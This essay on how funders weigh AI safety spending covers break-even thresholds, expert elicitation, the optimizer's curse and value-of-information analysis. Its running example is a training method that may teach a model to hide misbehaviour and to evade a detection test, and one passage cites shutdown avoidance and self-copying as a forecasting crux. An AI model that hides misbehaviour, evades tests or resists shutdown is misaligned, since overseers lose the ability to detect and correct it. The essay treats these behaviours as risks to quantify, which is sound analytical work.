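A rough calculation can show how much harm a programme must prevent to justify its cost. Suppose a government is considering a safety programme that would cost $10 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Brian Jackson of RAND cites estimates that this cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion. The programme would therefore pay for itself by preventing two failures of that size if we count only American firms' losses, or one if we count losses worldwide.

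Jackson also points out that many protective measures are useful even if the AI disaster never happens. Better defences against engineered diseases, for example, also help against natural ones. If such side benefits were worth $4 billion, the programme would need to prevent only $6 billion of damage from AI.

The threshold is far lower if the programme might prevent mass deaths. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades and the money would remove it entirely, spending 5 percent of national output every year could be justified. If the money would remove only half the risk, about half as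 much spending could be justified. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of output a year was worthwhile even without counting future generations.

If a life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme has to save 1,000 lives on average to break even. The United States has about 340 million people, so the programme would break even if it lowered the probability of everyone in the country dying by about 3 in a million. Almost any serious safety programme would probably meet this threshold, provided that the worst it can do is waste the money.

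If the programme might backfire, the cost hardly matters and the odds matter a great deal. Suppose it lowers the probability of everybody dying by 0.1 percentage points if it works and raises it by the same amount if it backfires. Either change is worth 340,000 lives, or $3.4 trillion. If q is the probability that it backfires, the break-even point, in billions of dollars, is:

3,400(1 − q) − 3,400q − 10 = 0
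q = 3,390 / 6,800 ≈ 0.4985

If the programme were free, the threshold would be 0.5. The $10 billion cost moves it by about 0.15 percentage points. So a study that tests only whether the benefits could cover the cost may strongly favour a programme that is more likely to do harm than good. Readers of a break-even study of safety work should check whether its model allows the work to make things worse.

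### When several inputs move together

Caldwell and colleagues changed one estimate at a time. This is easy to do and explain, but it can make a decision look safer than it is. Suppose the funder's best guess is that p is 0.15, which gives the grant an expected net benefit of 8.5 − 4.5, or 4 points. To reverse the decision, p would have to rise to 0.25 with the payoffs unchanged, or the harm would have to rise from 30 to about 57 with p unchanged. Both thresholds seem comfortably far from the funder's estimates.

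Now suppose that p is 0.22 and the harm is 40. Neither has reached its own threshold, but the expected net benefit is 7.8 − 8.8 = −1, so the funder should decline. Both could plausibly be higher than expected at the same time, because a more capable model is probably better at hiding its misbehaviour, and its developer is likely to give it more important work, where hidden misbehaviour does more damage.

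The funder can guard against this with a table that covers both inputs at once. For each probability of hiding, the table lists the largest harm, as a multiple of the benefit, at which the grant still breaks even.

| Probability of hiding | Largest harm, as a multiple of the benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1 |

Averaging the inputs can also mislead when two of them rise and fall together. Suppose the method is equally likely to end up in a weak model or a strong one. In the weak model, the chance of hiding is 0.05 and the harm would be 10 points, so the grant is worth 9.5 − 0.5, or 9. In the strong model, the chance is 0.35 and the harm would be 50, so the grant is worth 6.5 − 17.5, or −11. On average it is worth −1. But a funder who averages the inputs first will use a probability of 0.2 and a harm of 30, get 8 − 6, or 2, and make the grant.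 This calculation treats the large harm as no more likely than the small one, even though the model that could do the most damage is also the most likely to be hiding something. Working out the grant's value for each model and then averaging the results avoids this mistake.

Medical trials can share flaws. If small trials tend to exaggerate benefits, many estimates will be too high at once, and adjusting them one at a time will not show the full effect. Megnin-Viggars and colleagues therefore also fitted models in which small trials, or trials with industry funding, could all be biased in the same way. They found no evidence of either bias. A funder can similarly change one underlying assumption, such as how capable models will be in three years, along with everything that depends on it.

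### When the threshold is far away but the range is wide

A threshold far from the best guess is reassuring only if the best guess is fairly precise. If p is probably about 0.2 and almost certainly between 0.18 and 0.22, the funder can be confident that p is below the threshold of 0.25. If the best guess is 0.05 and values up to 0.6 are plausible, the threshold is five times the best guess, but p could still be well above it.

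*Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* (Wells, Bujkiewicz and Hubbard, 2022) compares the range within which an estimate can move without changing the recommendation with the range of values that the data leave plausible. If the plausible range extends beyond the range that preserves the recommendation, the recommendation may not be robust. The paper applies this check to programmes that help families with children under five prevent accidents at home. The most intensive package, which combined education, cheap or free equipment, fitting and a home safety inspection, did best both at getting families to have stair gates and at getting them to store household products safely. The recommendation was robust for stair gates but not for storage.

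The storage results show that the top-ranked option may not be the best one. The package was estimated to raise the odds of safe storage by a factor of 2.56 compared with usual care, but the plausible range ran from 0.57 to 15.15, so it might have made storage less safe. Wells and colleagues gave it a 37 percent chance of being the best of the seven options. The same package without the inspection had an estimated factor of 2.51. An official who had to choose at once could reasonably have chosen it instead, since it was almost as good and presumably cheaper.

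A wide range does not by itself make the leading option the wrong choice. With fixed payoffs, the expected net benefit of the grant depends only on the average value of p, however widely the possible values are spread. But people often give the most likely value when asked for a best guess, and the average can be much higher. Suppose the funder is 70 percent confident that researchers understand the training method, in which case the chance of hiding is 0.05. If they have misunderstood it, the chance is 0.75. The most likely value is far below the threshold of 0.25, but the average is:

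0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.26

The expected net benefit is 7.4 − 7.8 = −0.4, so the funder should decline the grant, even though it looked safe by a factor of five.

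## Estimating the probabilities and the size of the effects

A board that knows its break-even point still has to judge whether the true value is above or below it. It can draw on expert judgement and on the results of similar interventions elsewhere. Both have predictable errors, some of which the board can correct for.

### Asking experts

*Structured expert elicitation* is a way to turn experts' beliefs into numbers without letting the most senior or talkative person decide the answer. In the Delphi method, a common version, experts answer separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

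The board first chooses people who disagree. For a deception detector, it might ask two researchers who build such tools, two who think the tools mislead companies, someone who approves model releases, and a few forecasters with good track records on other subjects.

The board then asks everyone the same questions, worded so that later events can show the answers. "Will the tool create false assurance?" is too vague. A better question is "If a company adopts the tool, how likely is it to drop another safeguard within two years?" The board should ask the same about a company without the tool, because its decision depends on the difference between the two likelihoods. It should also ask how much harm would follow. It should request low and high figures along with the best guess because, as CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues, uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, and a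 single probability can hide that.

The experts write down their first estimates in private. If they hear a respected colleague's number first, they may move their own towards it, and ten estimates may then contain little more information than one. Next they exchange reasons, preferably anonymously. This often shows that they were picturing different things. For example, one expert may have assumed that companies would use the detector alongside human review, while another assumed that it would replace human review.

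A diagram can help them find such differences. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes software, developed for the research body of the US intelligence agencies, that combines the Delphi method with diagrams of causes and effects that give a probability for each link. Experts who draw such a diagram for the detector can see whether they disagree about how often it fails or about what companies do when it reports no problem.

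Finally, the experts revise their estimates in private and the board combines them. These estimates may still differ widely. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* considers what to do if reviewers who judge whether biological research could be misused still reach radically different conclusions after working in groups and hearing from the researchers. One suggestion is to give new reviewers the crucial considerations that earlier ones identified. Similarly, a funder can give new experts its list of routes to harm.

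### What an average hides

Suppose ten experts each estimate the net benefit of a grant, and all of them say +2. On a second panel, six say +10 and four say −10. The average is the same:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the board has to decide today and trusts everyone equally, it should treat the two grants alike. But nobody on the second panel believes the effect is +2. Some fact probably explains why the six disagree with the four, and learning it would show that the grant is either five times as good as the average estimate or harmful. If the board records only the average, it won't know to look for this fact.

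The sign of the overall estimate can also depend on how the board combines the experts' answers. If nine experts say +1 and one says −20, the median is +1 but the mean is −1.1. The dissenter may have noticed a way the intervention could cause harm that the others missed, or may be mistaken. The board should find out why that estimate is so low before choosing how to combine the answers.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

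In an *adversarial collaboration*, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 22 participants disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

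Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics. Nine of these were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, and two were experts in the field. The other eleven participants were experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested them. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

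| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, but only partly because of argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the rest of the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

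The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair from opposite camps, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that such a small change is partly to be expected, because two people who could foresee that one question would bring them together would already disagree less.

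Some of the dispute was about timing. For the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. A funder who counts only disasters before 2040 will therefore get very different estimates from the two groups, but a funder with a much longer horizon may get similar estimates.

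The combined estimate depends heavily on how the funder averages the two final medians. Their ordinary average is about 10 percent, but their geometric mean is about 1.5 percent. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, and it suits quantities that differ by large factors. If a programme is worth its cost only when the risk is above 5 percent, the choice of average determines whether to run it. The funder should check whether both methods lead to the same decision, and treat it as unsettled if they don't.

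The 22 forecasts also provide less evidence than 22 independent forecasts would. In both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new information. Updating this way is sensible, but it makes agreement within a camp weak evidence that the camp is right.

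The forecasts cannot show whether an intervention helps or harms. Two people who both put the risk at 20 percent may disagree about whether a deception detector would raise or lower it. The collaboration found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to distrust them. Many arguments that safety work backfires are of this kind, so someone who discounts the danger of AI because they distrust multi-step arguments should probably discount these too.

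Adversarial collaborations in other fields have changed more minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one described a change in beliefs, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. One scholar in the last group had learned when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did. A funder could use that sort of answer, because if an intervention helps under some conditions and harms under others, people may only need to restrict where they use it.

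### How often accepted practices fail

A *reference class* is a group of similar past cases whose outcomes give a starting estimate for a new one. Medicine has a large reference class. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) identifies 396 *medical reversals* among 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, published in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. In a medical reversal, a practice already in use proves no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care.

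Reversals made up 13 percent of the trials. But 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which could not count as reversals, so the rate among the 1,644 trials of established practices was about 24 percent.

Many of the practices in this 24 percent were useless rather than harmful, so the figure overstates the chance of doing harm. For example, 18 of 276 elderly people who received hip protectors broke a hip, compared with 20 of 285 who received only information. Other practices did real damage. When paramedics used a machine for chest compressions, 3.1 percent of cardiac arrest patients survived with good brain function, compared with 7.5 percent when they used their hands. Compression stockings for stroke patients were in between. They did not prevent blood clots, but 5 percent of the patients who wore them had problems such as skin damage, compared with 1 percent of those who did not.

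The 396 reversals include all of these. If one in five of the reversed practices were harmful, the rate of harm among the trials of established practices would be about 5 percent. The funder in the previous section had a threshold of 25 percent, so using the 20 percent rate instead of the 5 percent rate would turn a fairly clear decision into a near tie.

Even the 24 percent may not apply to medicine as a whole. Researchers are more likely to test an established practice if they already doubt it, and editors may favour surprising results. Both tendencies would push the rate up. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices could have affected their list and that three prominent journals may not represent the rest.

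Alignment researchers have no comparable record, partly because they seldom check one another's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations in substance. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, and Navaie calculates that the true rate of outside checking could be as high as 28 percent. Still, nobody can count how many alignment methods fail until researchers retest them, so the medical figure is at best a rough starting point for alignment.

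### Why the winning project looks better than it is

Suppose the board has estimates for thirty projects and funds the project with the highest estimate. That project may well be good, but its estimate is probably too high, because a project is more likely to come first if somebody has overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would be right on average over many repetitions.

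If three projects all have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1 unit, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. A board that trusts this estimate will be disappointed by an average of 0.85 units. With thirty such projects, the average disappointment grows to about 2 units, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If all three projects instead have a true value of −0.5, the highest estimate will still average +0.35, so selection can make a harmful project look beneficial.

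The problem is smaller when the projects' true values differ, because the board is then more likely to pick the best one. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They found an error in their simulation and published new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). If the true values of three projects are 1 unit apart, the board picks the best one 73 percent of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 units on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

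Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. Suppose the board's prior for the effect of a project, before costs, is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. An analyst then estimates an effect of +8, but the errors in such estimates have a standard deviation of 20. If both follow the usual bell curve, the estimate gets this much weight:

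10² / (10² + 20²) = 100 / 500 = 0.2

The prior gets the remaining 0.8, so the corrected estimate is:

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.6

The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of the square root of 0.2 × 20², or about 8.9, so the chance of a positive effect is about 57 percent. The analyst's uncorrected estimate implies a chance of about 66 percent. If the project costs 2 units, it seemed well worth funding before the correction, but it is not worth funding after it.

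The correction can also change which project ranks first. Suppose a second project has an estimate of +5 and a standard error of 5. Its estimate gets a weight of 100 / 125, or 0.8, so the corrected figure is 4 and the chance of a positive effect is about 81 percent. The board should prefer the second project to the first, even though its original estimate was lower.

With a prior centred on zero, the correction shrinks an estimate but never changes its sign. If similar projects have done 3 units of harm on average, the first project's corrected estimate becomes:

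0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−3) = −0.8

Much therefore depends on where the board centres the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the correction removes the bias only if the prior is right.

If the board has many estimates, it can work out the spread of the prior from them. The hierarchical methods that Smith and Winkler used are based on this idea. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) is by a statistician who had independently used similar methods in a paper published a year after theirs. Suppose the estimates for fifty past projects have a standard deviation of about 22.4, and their errors have a standard deviation of 20. Variances, which are the squares of standard deviations, add up, so the true effects have a variance of roughly 500 − 400 = 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

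The centre of the prior is harder to estimate. If every analyst overlooked the same route to harm and was therefore 5 units too optimistic, the fifty estimates would be just as spread out, but their average would be 5 units too high. The board could discover this only by comparing the estimates with what the projects actually did. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tested a correction of this kind at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong. This is a good reason to make some correction even with an imperfect prior. But technology companies like Meta can often measure how a change affects their users, whereas a funder of alignment work may never learn whether a project made a catastrophe more likely.

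A related problem arises when several people can each go ahead without the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes cases in which they disagree about the value of an initiative, so the most optimistic person decides. Suppose five groups have independently discovered the same safety result, and publishing it would do 5 units of harm. Each group estimates the net benefit with a standard error of 10 and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Any one group has a 31 percent chance of publishing, but the chance that at least one does is 84 percent. A group can correct for this without talking to the others. If it is alone in wanting to publish, it should ask why the others have held back, just as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less because winning suggests having overvalued the item.

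### Counting research years

Many funders measure how much research a programme produces instead of estimating its effect on risk. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned a detailed model of this kind in 2023 to compare student groups, prizes, conference events and other ways of drawing people into safety research. The model's unit is the *quality-adjusted research year* (QARY). One QARY is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (research on making models withstand inputs designed to fool them).

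The model's builders use weights to convert other work into QARYs. They count a professor as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist, and they value research a year from now 20 percent less than research today. The benefit of a programme is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the number without it. By this measure, a $5,200 conference social was worth 150 QARYs and a $9 million fellowship for secondary school students was worth 43, so the social was about 6,000 times better per dollar.

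The builders warned against taking such figures out of context and said that most of their inputs for student programmes began as quick, second-hand guesses. One reader who examined the code was surprised that a social event could add about half a research year per attendee. The top entry in a table of rough estimates is also the one most likely to be inflated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

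A programme can score below zero in this unit if it draws people away from research that the builders rate more highly. But the research never counts as harmful, because the lowest relevance they assign to any topic is 0. For a contest to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, the builders gave trojan research a relevance of 10. They assumed that most of the researchers in the contest already spent half their time on it and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average relevance of 5.05. They also assumed that the contest would shift 2 percent of the other work to trojans, raising the average to 5.15.

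Now suppose that trojan research does harm, perhaps because companies trust the detectors too much, and that its true relevance is −10. The same shift would lower the average from −4.95 to −5.05. The contest would have the same number of entrants, they would write the same papers, and as many of them would stay in the field, so nobody could detect the harm from these counts. The programmes that produce the most trojan research per dollar would also be the worst ones to fund.

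Research years are still worth counting because, as the builders point out, they are easier to estimate and check than changes in existential risk, which require strong assumptions about how research affects the world. The builders also suggest converting QARYs into changes in risk as a further step, and a funder can allow for harm when doing so. If each QARY has a 60 percent chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 1 unit of harm, a programme worth 150 QARYs has an expected value of 30 units. If the chances are 45 percent for good and 55 percent for harm, it is −15 units. To estimate these chances, the funder has to look at what people do with the research, for example whether companies that adopted earlier trojan detectors kept their other safeguards.

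## Calculating what further research is worth

A funder who has estimated the chance that a grant will do harm can often pay to learn more before deciding. The training method from earlier yields 10 points of net benefit if it removes a model's misbehaviour and −30 if the model has only learned to hide it. If the funder puts the chance of hiding at 20 percent, which is below the 25 percent threshold, it should make the grant, which is worth 8 − 6 = 2 points on average. But the grant still has a 20 percent chance of doing 30 points of net harm, which a good study might prevent.

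No study can be worth more than what the funder would gain from knowing the truth. Suppose an infallible study shows, before the decision, whether the misbehaviour is gone or only hidden. Four times in five it is gone, so the funder makes the grant and gains 10 points. One time in five it is hidden, so the funder declines and gets 0. The average is 8 points, compared with 2 without the study, so the study is worth 6.

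Those 6 points are the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI), the average gain from learning every uncertain input in the model before choosing. In words, it is the average of the best payoff in each state of the world, minus the best average payoff. As a formula:

EVPI = E[max NB(d, θ)] − max E[NB(d, θ)]

Here d is an option, θ is the true state of the world and NB is net benefit. "Max" picks the best option, and E takes the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The two terms differ only in their order. In the left-hand term the funder learns the state and then chooses, and in the right-hand term the funder has to choose first. For the grant:

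(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) − 2 = 6

The same figure, 6 points, is the average loss from the mistakes the funder would make without the study, since there is a 20 percent chance of losing 30 points. If the cheapest useful study costs 7 points, the funder should skip it and make the grant. If it costs 3 points, it might be worth buying, but only if its results are close enough to perfectly reliable.

| Chance of hiding | Better choice without a study | EVPI (points) |
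|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Fund | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | Fund | 3 |
| 0.20 | Fund | 6 |
| 0.25 | Either | 7.5 |
| 0.40 | Decline | 6 |
| 0.50 | Decline | 5 |
| 0.90 | Decline | 1 |

Below the threshold, the funder might mistakenly pay for a method that teaches a model to hide, so EVPI is 30p and rises with the chance of hiding. Above it, the funder might mistakenly turn down a method that works, so EVPI is 10(1 − p) and falls as that chance rises. EVPI peaks at 7.5 points when p is 0.25, where funding and declining have the same expected value. It is only 5 points at p = 0.5, where the funder is most uncertain about whether the model will learn to hide but has a fairly clear reason to decline.

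A wide range of possible effects does not make research valuable if the same choice is best across the whole range. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) work through a simple model of air pollution in a population that has 18,530 strokes a year. They estimate that halving the fine particles from transport would prevent between 118 and 806 of these. If halving them cost nothing, it would be worth doing at nearly every plausible figure, so the exact number would hardly matter. If it were worth the cost only when it prevented more than 400 strokes a year, the same uncertainty could easily lead to the wrong decision.

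### Learning one fact at a time

Few studies could settle everything at once. The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the average gain from learning only one uncertain input, or one group of inputs. Writing φ for that input:

EVPPI(φ) = E[max E(NB | φ)] − max E[NB]

The inner average, E(NB | φ), is what an option is worth once the funder knows φ but is still unsure of everything else.

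Suppose the funder is also unsure how much good the training method does when it works. The benefit is either 5 or 15 points, with equal chances, so it still averages 10 and the grant is still worth 2. If the funder learns the size of the benefit but not whether the model is hiding anything, the grant is worth one of two amounts:

benefit of 5: 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2, so decline and get 0
benefit of 15: 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 30 = 6, so fund

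The average of 0 and 6 is 3, which is 1 point better than deciding now. Learning whether the model is hiding is still worth 6 points.

Learning both is also worth 6 points, although the separate values add up to 7. If the funder knows that the misbehaviour is gone, they should make the grant whether the benefit is 5 or 15. If they know that the model is hiding the misbehaviour, the size of the benefit is irrelevant. So a funder who can find out whether the model is hiding the misbehaviour should spend nothing on also learning the size of the benefit.

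Two facts can also be worth more together than separately. As the threshold calculations showed, a 22 percent chance of hiding and a harm of 40 points reverse the decision only in combination. Suppose the benefit is again 10 points, the chance of hiding is either 8 or 22 percent, and the harm is either 20 or 40 points, with all four combinations equally likely. Learning either fact alone would never change the decision, so each is worth nothing by itself. But there is a one in four chance that both are at their higher values. A funder who knew they were would decline and avoid a loss of 1 point, so learning both facts is worth 0.25 points. A board that studies inputs individually and drops any with an EVPPI of zero would miss that value.

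### What a particular study is worth

Real studies make mistakes. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the average gain from one particular study, errors included. Suppose the funder can test models that have gone through the training. The test raises an alarm for 80 percent of the models that are hiding misbehaviour, but also for 10 percent of those that are not. If the chance of hiding is 20 percent, a hundred models would on average divide like this:

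| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 16 | 4 |
| Not hiding | 8 | 72 |

After an alarm, the chance of hiding is 16 in 24, or 67 percent, and the funder should decline. Without an alarm it is 4 in 76, or about 5 percent, and the funder should make the grant. The average result is:

0.72 × 10 − 0.04 × 30 = 6

Deciding without the test is worth 2 points, so the test is worth 4.

Now suppose the test catches only 12 percent of hiding models and still gives false alarms on 10 percent of the others. An alarm raises the chance of hiding from 20 to 23 percent, and no alarm lowers it to slightly under 20. Although an alarm is evidence of hiding, both figures are below the threshold, so the funder would make the grant either way and the test is worth nothing. At that false alarm rate, a test has to catch more than about 13 percent of hiding models before this funder should pay anything for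 it.

The value of a test also depends on what the funder believes beforehand. If the chance of hiding is 5 percent instead of 20, the test that catches 80 percent is worth only 0.25 points, because it will usually confirm what the funder already thought.

A funder can decide whether to buy a test by subtracting its cost from its EVSI, which gives the *expected net benefit of sampling*. If the 80 percent test costs 1 point, its net benefit is 3 points. A better test that catches 95 percent of hiding models, with 5 percent false alarms, has an EVSI of 5.3 points. If it costs 3 points, its net benefit is only 2.3 points, so the cheaper test is the better buy. Medical researchers use the same subtraction to choose how many patients to enrol in a trial. Results that arrive late are worth less, so the funder should also subtract the value lost by waiting.

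All of this assumes that the funder knows how good the test is. A model that has learned to hide misbehaviour during training may hide it from the test as well. Suppose the chance of hiding is 40 percent, so that without a test the funder would decline. The funder believes that the test catches 80 percent of hiding models, makes the grant whenever there is no alarm, and expects to gain 3 points on average. If the test really catches 12 percent, the average result is:

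0.54 × 10 − 0.352 × 30 = −5.2

The funder would have done better without the test. Information is worth at least zero to someone who knows how far to trust it, but its value can be negative for someone who trusts it too much.

### From two outcomes to many

The examples so far have only a few possible outcomes. If net benefit can take any value and follows the usual bell curve, EVPI for a choice between acting and not acting is:

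EVPI = σ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], where z = |μ| / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the net benefit of acting, and z = |μ|/σ is the number of standard deviations between the mean and zero. φ(z) is now the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z. So 1 − Φ(z) is the chance that the choice favoured by the mean is wrong.

EVPI is about 0.4σ when the average is exactly zero, 0.08σ when the average is one standard deviation from zero, and less than 0.01σ when it is two standard deviations away.

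The project that is best to fund may not be the one most worth studying. Of the two projects whose estimates the board corrected for the optimizer's curse, the one with the vaguer estimate has an average net benefit of −0.4 units after its cost of 2 units. The standard deviation is 8.9. The board should decline it, but its EVPI is about 3.4 units, so a study costing 1 unit might well be worth buying. The project with the firmer estimate has an average benefit of 4 units before costs, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If it also costs 2 units, the board should fund it, but its EVPI is only about 1 unit.

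Most models have many uncertain inputs and no simple formula, so analysts use simulation. They give each input a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value for each input, calculates the net benefit of every option, and repeats this thousands of times. Each set of values represents one way the world might be. To find EVPI, the analyst takes the net benefit of the best option in each set, averages these figures, and subtracts the average net benefit of the option with the highest average across all sets.

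Computing EVPPI used to take about a million model runs. The analyst had to fix the input of interest at one value, run the model perhaps a thousand times while everything else varied, and repeat this for a thousand other values. Strong, Oakley and Brennan found a shortcut that needs only one set of draws, and Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, extended it to a wider range of problems. The analyst fits a curve for each option that estimates its average net benefit at each value of the input of interest. For each draw, the analyst takes the highest estimate, then averages these across draws and subtracts the value of deciding now. A similar method gives EVSI, using curves that predict net benefit from simulated study results instead of the input.

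### Claxton's argument against significance tests

The ideas come from statistical decision theory. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer first set them out in detail in the 1960s, and engineers and environmental risk analysts used them before health economists did. Karl Claxton then used them to challenge a practice that medical researchers took for granted.

Researchers usually ask whether a new treatment's advantage is *statistically significant*, which by convention means that a difference at least that large would appear less than 5 percent of the time if the treatments were equally good. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, called such rules "arbitrary and entirely irrelevant" to the decision about which treatment to use. A health service should choose the treatment with the higher average benefit, whether or not the difference is significant, and use the remaining uncertainty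 only to decide whether to seek more evidence.

*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance*, a statistician's blog post, explains that patients have to receive one treatment or the other, so refusing the new one is a choice that can also be wrong. Giving patients the worse treatment does the same damage whether it is the new one or the old one. A rule that keeps the old treatment until the evidence against it is overwhelming therefore favours it merely because it came first.

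*Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* (Claxton, Neumann and colleagues, 2000) applies this to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug's trial had lasted only 24 weeks, so nobody knew how long the effect would last. The researchers used the guesses of 13 clinical experts, which averaged 78 weeks. They treated the guesses as one shared opinion because they thought counting them as 13 independent pieces of evidence would be far too optimistic. Valuing each additional year of good health at $50,000, they estimated that the drug was worth $1,220 per patient after costs over about four years, with a standard deviation of $2,168. The chance that the drug was worth its cost was 68 percent.

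A significance test would reject the drug. In Claxton's view that would throw away $1,220 per patient on average. The bell-curve formula gives an EVPI of about $390 per patient, or $390 million for every million patients. (This is an approximation, because a true bell curve with those figures would put the chance at 71 percent.)

Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than failing to do good, and who therefore wants a stricter standard for new interventions, can count each unit of harm as two or three units in the net benefit. This makes the standard stricter when more harm is possible, whereas the 5 percent rule is the same for a skin cream and a heart drug. A better argument for significance tests is that averages tend to be inflated when enthusiasts produce them, and the tests screen out some of the worst cases. However, the correction for the optimizer's curse deals with that problem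 more directly. Vickers and colleagues also point out that proving a significant net benefit for a model that predicts patients' risk of disease could take a sample of millions, so demanding proof would often mean never using a helpful model.

Claxton's argument is weaker when a decision is hard to undo, or when adopting something makes it harder to study. Later work at York dealt with those cases. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* reports that NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England, recommended value-of-information analysis in its 2008 methods guide and kept the recommendation in the 2013 edition. York wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, but the change in the guide is documented.

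### Aneurysms and juvenile delinquency

An aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery, and it can kill if it bursts. Some bulges in the abdomen involve the arteries to the kidneys and are hard to repair. Surgeons can open the abdomen or pass a fabric tube up through the blood vessels. The tube has windows that let blood through to the kidneys, and it costs about £16,500. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* (Ciani, Epstein and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods and found no randomised trials. Of the studies that adjusted for differences between patients, one suggested that the tube cut the odds of dying around the time of the operation to about a fifth, and another suggested that it multiplied them by five.

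On average the tube seemed to give patients about 0.2 extra years of good health, at a cost of roughly £75,000 per year gained. British officials usually pay no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for such a year. At the £20,000 limit the tube had a 9 percent chance of being good value, so the decision on existing evidence was to reject it.

The EVPI for all British patients over ten years was £11.2 million. Ciani and colleagues concluded that a large, long trial would not be worth its cost. But 92 percent of the value came from uncertainty about deaths around the time of the operation, and investigators can count those within weeks. A short trial, or a careful comparison without randomisation, might therefore be worth paying for. Without the breakdown by input, officials might have given up on research or commissioned the wrong trial. The total would be higher if it included patients in other countries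 that used the results.

Eeren, Schawo and colleagues (2015) applied the method outside medicine in *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions*. They compared two Dutch programmes for adolescents who commit crimes or might do so. One is a family therapy that costs about €10,900 per adolescent. The other, the Course House, is a foster home where several adolescents live for about ten months, at about €37,800 each. Eeren and colleagues valued a year without crime at €71,700. At that value, the Course House was better by €22,500 per adolescent on average, but it was better in only 57 percent of 10,000 simulations.

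In one simulation the family therapy was worth €650,000 and the Course House €481,000, so choosing the Course House would have lost €169,000. In another the Course House was ahead, so choosing it lost nothing. The average loss across all the simulations was €46,000 per adolescent. About 825 adolescents a year were eligible, which came to 3,820 over five years after discounting, so perfect information was worth about €176 million.

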